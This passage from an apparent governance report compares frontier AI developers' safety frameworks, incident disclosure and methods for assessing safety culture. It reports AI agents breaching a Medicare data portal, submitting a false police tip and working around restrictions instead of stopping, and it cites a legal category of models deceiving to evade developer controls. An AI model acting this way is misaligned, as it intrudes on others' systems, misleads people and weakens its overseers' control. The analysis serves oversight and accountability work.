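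The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that cites a standard but ignores it therefore takes some legal risk. The risk is small if the claim is vague, because investigators would struggle to prove that a standard had not "informed" a company's approach.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. That would fix the main weakness of the California clause, which is that each developer chooses both the standards and what counts as following them.

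### Six developers on the same documents

xAI put all three of the main names into one sentence of the framework it published on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) released a separate compliance document on 28 May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Google seems to have no separate document for California. Its current text is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, and it has also described its use of standards in a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary international reporting scheme.

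The other three are harder to compare. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its earlier framework and describes its governance at some length. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California, but its clearest public statement about a standard is in its *Voluntary Commitments*. Microsoft's clearest statement is in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which covers all of its AI work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) outlines processes to which the company can apply best practices "as they mature". The Anthropic and Microsoft statements below therefore don't show how well either company has addressed the California clause.

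| Developer | Standards or guidance named | What the developer says it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, Frontier Model Forum practices | "References" them, evaluates them in annual reviews and integrates them into benchmarks and safeguards |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST framework, METR's proposal for scaling policies | Its approach is "informed by" the first two and "draws on" the third |
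| Google DeepMind | RAND's security levels; Forum reports in a footnote; neither NIST nor ISO | Sets security goals in line with RAND's levels |
| Google, to the OECD | NIST framework | Builds its list of risks on guidelines such as this one |
| Meta | None in its account of assessing risks and approving releases | Uses a "Lines of Defense" model and refers to industry best practices |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | Holds a certificate, which it describes as independent validation |
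| Microsoft | NIST framework | Aligns its work with Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and adds a central review before release |

Anthropic's statement is the only one in the table backed by an outside assessment. xAI's is the most specific of the others because it mentions an annual review, and whether that review took place is a question of fact. But xAI gives an odd example of how it integrates the standards into benchmarks, which is "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus". WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that measures a model's hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are about how an organisation manages AI, and neither offers a basis for deciding whether a virology question belongs in a test. The Forum does publish advice on testing for biological risks, so the example may refer to that. An investigator could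 ask xAI which questions it changed, and after which review.

Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels is more informative, although the levels come from a research institute and are not a national or international standard. Google's framework recommends a level for each dangerous capability, from "2+" for help with biological or cyber attacks to 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of a Google AI research team. Each level describes the capability of the attackers that the defences should stop, so security experts can debate whether Google has reached it. According to a footnote, Google adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures RAND lists for each level.

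A customer who counted citations would rank xAI ahead of Google DeepMind. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who considered evidence from outside the frameworks, gave xAI the lowest governance grade of the five large developers. A developer can cite a standard in one sentence, so citations were never likely to distinguish these developers.

### What the developers promise when something goes wrong

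A better test of safety culture is how quickly a developer finds its own problems and tells the people affected, since outsiders sometimes learn the dates. Most of the frameworks include a passage on this.

Under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, OpenAI can learn of possible incidents from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Response teams investigate the cause and contain the harm, and the company then determines whether the law requires it to report the incident or whether other outreach is "advisable". xAI assigns "risk owners" to watch for incidents through testing, internal alerts and public comments on X. It doesn't commit to a review after an incident, but says it "may perform a post-mortem" on what could have prevented the event, and sensibly gives safety culture as an example of what to examine.

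Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to "overall public safety". This threshold would exclude most incidents. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes other parts of the update but finds the new governance section thin. Google doesn't explain there who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

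Meta reports critical incidents "as appropriate" and is still developing a procedure for staff who want to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the framework. Meta promises anonymity, regular updates and protection from retaliation, but every report would also reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, the two executives who decide on releases. An evaluator might hesitate to report that one of them ignored a test result. California's law addresses this problem. Companies must show staff reports to their officers and directors every quarter, but they need not show a report to an officer it accuses.

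The law is also much stricter about retaliation than about standards. Suppose an evaluator reports a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, misses a promotion and sues. If she shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have passed her over anyway. Marlow, the invented developer whose managers quietly hold back people who report problems, could easily lose such a case. But somebody has to sue, and the protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed the protection for contractors when they amended the bill.

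None of the passages on incidents gives a number of days. The law does, but only for a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
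- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

### Grok 4 without a model card

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's safety tests and known limits. The card is dated 20 August, about six weeks later. During that time customers could use the model without knowing how it had done on those tests.

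xAI does not seem to have broken its own framework. The draft in force at the time covered only future models that were not yet in development, and xAI has since dated the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024, five months before the draft. On that reading the draft never applied to Grok 4.

GOVERN 4.3, the NIST clause on enabling testing, incident identification and information sharing, would not have required a model card either. xAI could have met it by testing the model thoroughly and sharing the results among its own engineers. The neighbouring clause on communicating impacts "more broadly" fits better, but it sets no deadline, so a card published in August satisfies it as well as one published in July. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on corrective action, applies only when a firm fails to meet a requirement, so it would not apply if xAI had no rule that a card must accompany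 a launch.

California's law now requires a large developer to publish a transparency report, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model. A launch like Grok 4's would violate the law on the first day, provided the model was above the computing threshold.

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, nearly six months before it cited the three standards, so the release doesn't show that xAI ignores them now. But xAI could have cited them in July and still released Grok 4 without a card, so the citation reveals little about its practices.

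### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In this case, OpenAI made the claim first. It published its description of the incident response plan less than five weeks before the end of June, so the people who ran the plan should have remembered it well.

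OpenAI can cite its plan as meeting GOVERN 4.3, which doesn't require the plan to work quickly. Another NIST clause, MANAGE 4.3, is harder to satisfy because it describes organisations telling the people affected by an incident. But this clause has no deadline either, so OpenAI could reply that the government eventually found out.

Under clause 10.2, whether the delay was a nonconformity depends on OpenAI's internal rules. If the plan requires staff to notify the owner of a breached system within, say, three days, then missing that deadline is a nonconformity that the company would have to correct. If the plan leaves notification to the staff's judgement, as the public description suggests, a wait of two months or more may not break any rule. ISO/IEC 42001 also has a control on communicating incidents, but it requires a plan for telling users of the AI system, and the Australian government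 was affected as the owner of the portal that the agent breached, not as a user.

The California deadline probably didn't apply, because a minor breach of a health portal doesn't resemble any of the four kinds of critical incident. Even where it does apply, the 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that hardly monitors its agents can notice an incident months later than one that watches closely and still report on time.

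### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about Claude's actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

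Clause 10.2 matters more here because Anthropic holds a certificate. If the company had a rule that models under test must not act on real websites, the tip was a nonconformity. Anthropic's response in October resembles what the clause requires, since the company looked for similar cases and changed how it runs its tests. The weak point is the time before that response, because how soon a firm notices a problem depends on its monitoring, and clause 9.1 lets the firm decide what to monitor and when. A developer that reviewed its agents' logs every quarter could keep to its schedule and still not notice a tip from early July until the end of September.

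GOVERN 4.3 adds little, because Anthropic did identify the incident and the clause applies equally to a discovery after two hours and one after two months.

| Case | Delay | Breach of GOVERN 4.3? | Breach of ISO clause 10.2? | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About six weeks from release to model card | No | Only if xAI's own rules required a card at launch | xAI's release procedure in July 2025 |
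| Medicare portal | Two to four months from breach to notice | Not clearly, because a plan existed | Possibly, if the plan set a time limit for telling owners of affected systems | The plan, and the date on which staff first knew |
| Philadelphia tip | About two months from tip to report | Not clearly, because Anthropic found it | Not clearly, because the clause sets no deadline | The log review schedule, and the date of the first alert |

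An assessor who applied the two clauses literally could pass all three developers. The police and the prime minister judged the delays by the ordinary expectation that someone whose system intrudes on yours will tell you soon. Neither clause includes that expectation.

### Whether the certificates covered the activity

A certificate could still have helped if an auditor had examined the teams involved. xAI's framework cites ISO/IEC 42001 but claims no certificate, so at most xAI chose to consult clause 10.2. OpenAI's listed ISO certificates cover security and privacy. OpenAI describes the programme behind them as protecting the company's own assets, such as model weights and customer data, so an auditor could find no faults in it without examining what OpenAI's agents do to other people's computers.

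It is unclear whether Anthropic's certificate covers internal evaluations, because the company named no products or activities when it announced the certificate. Evaluations could be in scope because testing is part of a model's life cycle, but a certificate limited to the service that customers buy might exclude them. If they are in scope, the next surveillance audit is a good opportunity to examine the Philadelphia case, including whether and when Anthropic recorded a nonconformity.

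### How much an incident should count against a developer

There is a good case for not holding the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents against the two companies. Developers that run more agents will have more accidents, however careful they are. Both incidents did little direct harm. Outsiders know about many such cases only because the developers published them. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, but a developer that disclosed none could have had as many.

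Some invented rates illustrate this argument. Suppose that 80% of sound developers and 80% of unsound ones have an incident of this kind in a given year, so having an incident is not evidence either way. Suppose also that sound developers find and publish 60% of their incidents, and unsound ones 15%. A reader will then see a published incident from 48% of sound developers and 12% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a reader who was 50% confident that a developer was sound should be 80% confident after seeing a published incident.

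The delay counts against the developer. If 20% of sound developers' disclosures come two months late or more, compared with 60% of unsound developers', lateness has a likelihood ratio of one third. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.3, or a 57% probability that the developer is sound. On these assumptions, a late disclosure is slightly better evidence of a sound developer than silence, and much weaker evidence than a prompt disclosure.

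A developer also deserves less credit for publishing if it had no choice. If the police or a journalist already knew, an unsound developer would publish too, and the ratio of 4 would shrink towards 1. An assessor should find out who noticed first. Anthropic's decision to stop live internet access in its evaluations deserves some credit apart from the disclosure, because the change makes testing less realistic and a company that only wanted good publicity could have skipped it.

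xAI chose Grok 4's release date and knew on the day of the launch that it had published no card. An accident can happen to a careful developer, so the missing card is better evidence about a developer's priorities than either of the other two events, even though it harmed nobody directly.

California's reporting system will do little to help outsiders make these comparisons. Both incident reports and the reports staff make under the whistleblower rules are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish annual summaries of both, but it will anonymise and combine the details. Readers will be able to see how many incidents the industry reported, but not which company was slow to report them.

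A customer can ask the developer for four dates: when the event happened, when a monitoring system or a person first flagged it, when it reached someone with authority to act, and when the developer told those affected. A long first gap points to poor monitoring, which more staff and better tools can fix. A long second gap suggests that people hesitated to pass on bad news or that managers didn't want to hear it, and a long third gap means that someone in charge knew and waited. The public accounts of the Medicare and Philadelphia cases give only the total delay, so they don't show whether a log entry went unnoticed or an executive kept quiet.

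## Texts and inspections that ask more about culture

The dates of an incident can show where a warning stalled, but not why. To find out why, an assessor has to learn whether staff felt able to speak up and how managers responded when they did. None of the four sets of documents requires a developer to show either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring this, and nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have gone further still, mostly by inspecting organizations in person.

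### Seven indicators in the EU code

Companies can sign the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. However, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the objectives reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

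In Measure 8.3 of that chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for severe risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The second phrase is milder than the IAEA's "overriding priority". The measure then lists seven examples of indicators.

| Indicator, shortened | Could a customer or journalist check it? | Evidence inside the company |
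|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Hardly | Messages to staff |
| 2. Staff can challenge decisions about severe risks | No | Recorded objections and what followed |
| 3. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and risk staff are independent enough | Partly, if the company publishes its reporting lines | Bonus rules and promotion records |
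| 4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Only if the company publishes the results | Questions, response rates and answers by team |
| 5. Staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | No | The reports and their outcomes |
| 6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it readily available | Yes, if the policy is on its website | Annual notices to staff |
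| 7. The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about severe risks | A proven case would disprove it, but nothing public could confirm it | Personnel files of those who reported |

Indicators 4 and 5 are the most useful because they describe results. By contrast, a Northern Ireland Audit Office (2026) checklist for public bodies includes the good practice statement that "there are regular attitude surveys" of staff confidence in the arrangements for raising concerns. A public body with frightened staff could truthfully tick that box if it surveyed them regularly. The EU indicator requires the survey to find that staff are comfortable, but the code doesn't specify what share of staff must be comfortable or how many reports make a channel "actively used".

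Indicator 6 is the easiest for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more. In survey answers published in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said its policy was not public and Z.ai preferred not to answer. But the code gives a website only as an example of how to make the policy available to workers, so a company that posts its policy on an internal page can still meet the indicator.

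Indicator 7 would not cover the three employees at Marlow, the invented developer that passes over staff who report problems. It forbids "any direct or indirect detrimental action", which is broad enough to include a missed promotion. But it protects only people who take information about severe risks to the authorities, and the three employees used the internal channel. Marlow could therefore deny any retaliation of the kind the indicator describes.

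The larger weakness is that all seven indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or". A developer could point to an email in which the chief executive explained the safety framework, cite indicator 1 and stop there. Measure 8.3 has no equivalent of the stricter test in Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, which the code presumes a company has fulfilled if it adheres to all of four arrangements. Under one of them, the executive in charge of monitoring risk management and conducting risk assessments "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. If Marlow put its head of product in charge of safety tests, it would lose the presumption and have to argue that it met Measure 8.1 in some other way. The Frontier Model Forum stopped short of requiring this separation of roles.

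The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, can see more than a customer can. Signatories give it a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The report must explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outside experts influenced the decision, but not whether any staff objected. The Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory for its staff survey, but a signatory that relied on other indicators might never have run one.

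### A European standard for high-risk systems

In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, a quality management standard for the AI Act. Bologa explained at CEPA that once the Commission formally recognised the standard, companies that followed it would be presumed to comply with the Act. Digital Policy Alert dates that recognition to 14 October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this legal effect.

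However, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard supports compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A frontier developer that only supplies a general-purpose model has other duties under the Act.

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain in their slides for the certifier BSI, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, that "quality" in this standard means conformity with regulation. They estimate that, for a provider with no high-risk systems, about 47% of the standard is fully assessable and another 37% is assessable after reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, the regulatory core, has no content for such a provider. They conclude that the provider could use the standard as a management tool but not to demonstrate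 regulatory conformity.

EN 18286 is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about incidents and, at least in draft, weaker on channels for reporting concerns. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft, requires a provider to report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone died and 15 days otherwise. The duty applies once the provider finds a causal link with its AI system or considers one reasonably plausible, so a slow investigation could still delay a report. Culture appears in a note, as it does in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft copies ISO's guidance on a channel for reporting concerns, including protection from reprisals, but says only that a provider "can" set one up. In ISO/IEC 42001, the channel is a control that a firm has to justify leaving out. The committee may have revised these passages before publication.

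Standards outside AI have gone further in addressing culture. ISO 10010 (ISO, 2022), which gives guidance on quality culture, has sections on deciding what to measure, measuring it and evaluating the result. The final draft of the new ISO 9001, *Quality management systems*, would require top management to demonstrate "quality culture, and ethical behavior". ISO could also turn the note on culture in ISO/IEC 42001 into a requirement, although an auditor would still need to know what evidence to accept.

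### Trait lists and surveys in the nuclear industry

The US nuclear industry has spent decades on that problem. Its main list is *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plant operators run. The document lists ten traits, such as a questioning attitude and an environment for raising concerns, and breaks each into attributes that an assessor can look for in people's behaviour.

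The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, has used a similar list. One version has 13 components, including decision-making, resources, the corrective action programme, and "Preventing, Detecting, and Mitigating Perceptions of Retaliation". The word "perceptions" makes this last component harder to satisfy than a ban on retaliation. Marlow's managers could sincerely deny retaliating, but an operator whose staff believed that colleagues had lost promotions for reporting would have to detect that belief and address it.

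Surveys are the usual way to measure such beliefs. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) describes one in which staff rate 39 statements, based on INPO's traits, from 1 to 5. A contractor ran it in 2017 and again in 2020, found statistically significant improvement in several categories of question, and compared the results with its performance indicators. Repeating a survey at one organisation suits frontier AI better than comparing many organisations, because there are few developers.

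A survey is useful to a regulator only if its scores are related to safety. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, studied this connection at US nuclear plants. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO, so the study had support from both the regulator and the industry. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite it among their evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. It is harder to establish which causes which. A good culture may prevent faults, but staff at a plant that runs smoothly also have fewer reasons to complain about its culture.

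Even a real connection may reveal little about a single plant. Suppose, purely for illustration, that survey scores and performance have a correlation of 0.4 and that both follow a bell curve. The probability that a plant in the better half on the survey is also in the better half on performance is then

1/2 + arcsin(0.4)/π ≈ 0.63

compared with 0.5 for a plant picked at random. With a correlation of 0.7, the probability would be about 0.75. A regulator could use such scores to decide which plant to visit first, but would be unwise to close a plant because of them.

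The choice of survey questions also matters. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of one plant, found that a scale designed to measure safety culture did not distinguish between groups of staff who should have differed. A developer's survey could likewise look professional but give its safety evaluators and its sales team the same score.

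For this reason, nuclear assessors seldom rely on a survey alone. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* draws on six years of surveys, one-on-one interviews with managers and focus groups with other staff. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a department at a nuclear plant that seemed to have a culture problem and used its survey to start a wider self-assessment. Under an industry guideline on file at the NRC, plant managers are to consider corrective action records, performance trends, inspections, audits and employee concerns together. The guideline also provides for several outside reviews.

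### A reactor that stayed shut

In February 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered serious damage to the head of the reactor vessel. By late 2003 the company had replaced the head and finished other repairs, but the NRC still refused to let the reactor restart because the company had not made enough progress in restoring its safety culture, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC* recounts. The delay cost the company money.

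The NRC didn't need a precise culture standard to do this. Even its later policy statement, from June 2011, only encourages plant owners to have a positive safety culture, which Lochbaum (2014) complains about in *NRC and Safety Culture*. The NRC's leverage at Davis-Besse was its control over the restart. No regulator has comparable experience of holding back a finished AI model until the developer's culture improves.

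The Union of Concerned Scientists also reports a survey of the NRC's own staff, in which only 61% thought that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. The Future of Life Institute's best practice for AI developers is at least 70% agreement with a similar statement, so the nuclear regulator might not meet it. The questions are not identical, but the comparison shows how hard it is to choose a pass mark. A regulator should find out what well-run organisations score on the same question before it fails a developer for scoring 65%.

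### How the Dutch central bank inspects behaviour

After the 2008 financial crisis, De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, began to inspect behaviour and culture at the banks and insurers it supervises. It describes the approach in its book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015). An inspection usually concentrates on one subject, such as how a board makes important decisions, and proceeds roughly as follows:

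1. The inspectors read board minutes, strategy papers and other internal documents.
2. They survey staff or managers, or ask them to assess themselves.
3. They interview board members and senior managers individually.
4. They sit in on a board meeting and watch who speaks, who stays silent and how the chair responds to disagreement.
5. They compare these sources, looking for patterns of behaviour and for the group dynamics and beliefs that might explain them.
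6. They discuss the findings with the board, press for changes where they see a risk, and later check what has changed.

At Marlow, the minutes of a release meeting might record that the board "discussed and accepted" an evaluator's concerns. But an inspector at the meeting might see the head of product cut the evaluator off after two minutes while everyone else looked at the table. Inspectors could then use interviews to find out whether this happened often and why nobody intervened.

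The method depends on much more than a written standard. The central bank employs organisational psychologists alongside ordinary supervisors. It has legal powers over the firms, has access to their boards and can return, so a firm can't refuse to continue. The method also relies heavily on judgement, because no clause specifies, for example, how many interruptions in a meeting indicate a poorly functioning board. Two teams might interpret the same meeting differently, and directors may behave better when an inspector is present. Comparing observations with documents, surveys and interviews reduces these problems but does not remove them.

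A company can use some of these techniques without waiting for a regulator. The Institute of Internal Auditors – Australia's *Auditing Risk Culture* gives internal auditors behavioural indicators and audit techniques. But internal auditors work for the company they examine, so a developer like Marlow could set aside an unwelcome report without disclosing it.

### What outside auditors of frontier developers would see

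AI developers have no supervisor with the Dutch central bank's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors fill much of the gap. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. Depending on the purpose of the audit, they could have access to governance records, staff interviews, training processes and the allocation of computing power. The allocation of computing power could show whether a safety team gets the resources that the developer's leaders promise.

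The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

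Brundage and colleagues consider safety culture slow to change, so they would assess it in depth periodically. They would add reviews after events such as a serious incident or a new release, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as model behavior. The reviews after events are especially important for culture because, even if people's attitudes change slowly, managers can start ignoring evaluators within days of a competitor announcing a launch date. An assessment done months earlier would not show this.

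Auditors would need more than access to reach a verdict. They would judge a company against its own policies, the regulations that apply to it and industry best practices, so their judgments could be as vague as those standards. The proposal partly addresses this by letting auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. For example, an auditor could check what happened to every serious report staff made in the past year.

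Brundage and colleagues also propose stronger safeguards for auditors' independence than the ISO scheme has. They call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors, and government would approve its standards. Several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from the plan. This is a reason to examine the payment rules closely, but it doesn't weaken the case for letting someone other than the developer read the records.

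### Whether exact indicators can survive being used

The best objection to specific culture indicators is that developers will work to meet them and forget their purpose. A developer that has to show an active reporting channel can tell managers to file reports, and one that has to show good survey results can coach its staff. Indicators also burden honest companies, whose safety staff spend time collecting evidence that they could have spent testing models. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and the IAEA's panel warned against treating its own questions as a yes-or-no test.

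Some numbers show how gaming could work under indicator 5. Suppose Marlow received only three reports last year, all serious, and punished the people who filed them. An assessor who reads all three will probably notice. If Marlow's managers add 37 trivial reports about broken links and meeting rooms, the channel looks busy, and an assessor who picks five of the 40 at random misses all three serious ones with probability

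(37/40) × (36/39) × (35/38) × (34/37) × (33/36) ≈ 0.66

The padding costs Marlow an afternoon, and it makes the company look better on the count while hiding the reports that matter.

But a developer doesn't need to game a vague indicator. It can satisfy "promote a healthy risk culture" with a memo, and nobody can show that it failed. Under the likelihood-ratio test, a pass that every developer gets is no evidence of a sound culture. Passing an exact indicator is still some evidence even if some unsound developers fake it, as long as others fail. The certification studies support this, since poorly run ISO 14001 plants did no better than uncertified ones yet held the same certificate as well-run plants.

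An exact indicator also gives an assessor something to investigate. Marlow's files would contain the trivial reports, with dates and names. An assessor who saw that 37 of them arrived in one week could set them aside and ask for every report that concerned a model release. It is therefore better to publish what the assessor will examine and what counts as evidence, but let the assessor choose the cases, the interview questions and the timing. The indicator can then be exact without the company knowing which five reports to prepare.

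Only someone with access to a developer can check what is behind its figures. A magazine that ranked developers by the number of reports they published would reward padding and couldn't detect it. Outsiders are safer relying on a few facts that are hard to fake, such as a delayed launch, than on a long list of culture statistics.

### Calder and Marlow survey their staff

Indicator 4 is a good test of the EU code because it describes a result and combines three questions: whether staff are comfortable raising concerns about severe risks, know the channels for doing so, and understand the safety framework. Calder, the developer that delayed a launch over an evaluator's finding, and Marlow give their staff the same training, so both would do well on the second and third questions. If 95% of Marlow's staff know the channels, 90% understand the framework and only 40% are comfortable raising concerns,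 the average is still 75%. A regulator should check the comfort score separately.

Even a survey can mislead, because people who are afraid to report a problem may also be afraid to answer it. Suppose each company has 300 employees, 80% of comfortable staff answer honestly, and only 20% of uncomfortable staff answer at all.

| | Calder | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who are comfortable raising concerns | 255 of 300 (85%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
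| Comfortable staff who answer | 204 | 96 |
| Uncomfortable staff who answer | 9 | 36 |
| Response rate | 71% | 44% |
| "Comfortable" as a share of answers | 96% | 73% |
| "Comfortable" as a share of all staff | 68% | 32% |

Marlow would clear a 70% threshold even though most of its staff are uneasy. The response rate is a warning sign. As the last row suggests, a simple correction is to count non-respondents as not comfortable and lower the threshold to perhaps 50%. Calder would then pass and Marlow would fail.

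Marlow could respond by making the survey compulsory. Employees who doubted its anonymity would probably choose the safe answer, and the score would rise again. An outside body would therefore have to run the survey, keep the individual answers and choose the wording. The code requires only that the surveys be anonymous, so a company could ask staff whether they "value open communication" and report an excellent result.

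A company-wide figure also gives little weight to the people whose silence would be most dangerous. If Marlow has eight evaluators who test models for severe risks, the total would change by less than three percentage points even if all eight were afraid to speak. Publishing their answers separately would let managers easily guess who wrote what. For a group that small, an assessor would have to meet each evaluator in private and ask what happened the last time they brought their managers a bad result.
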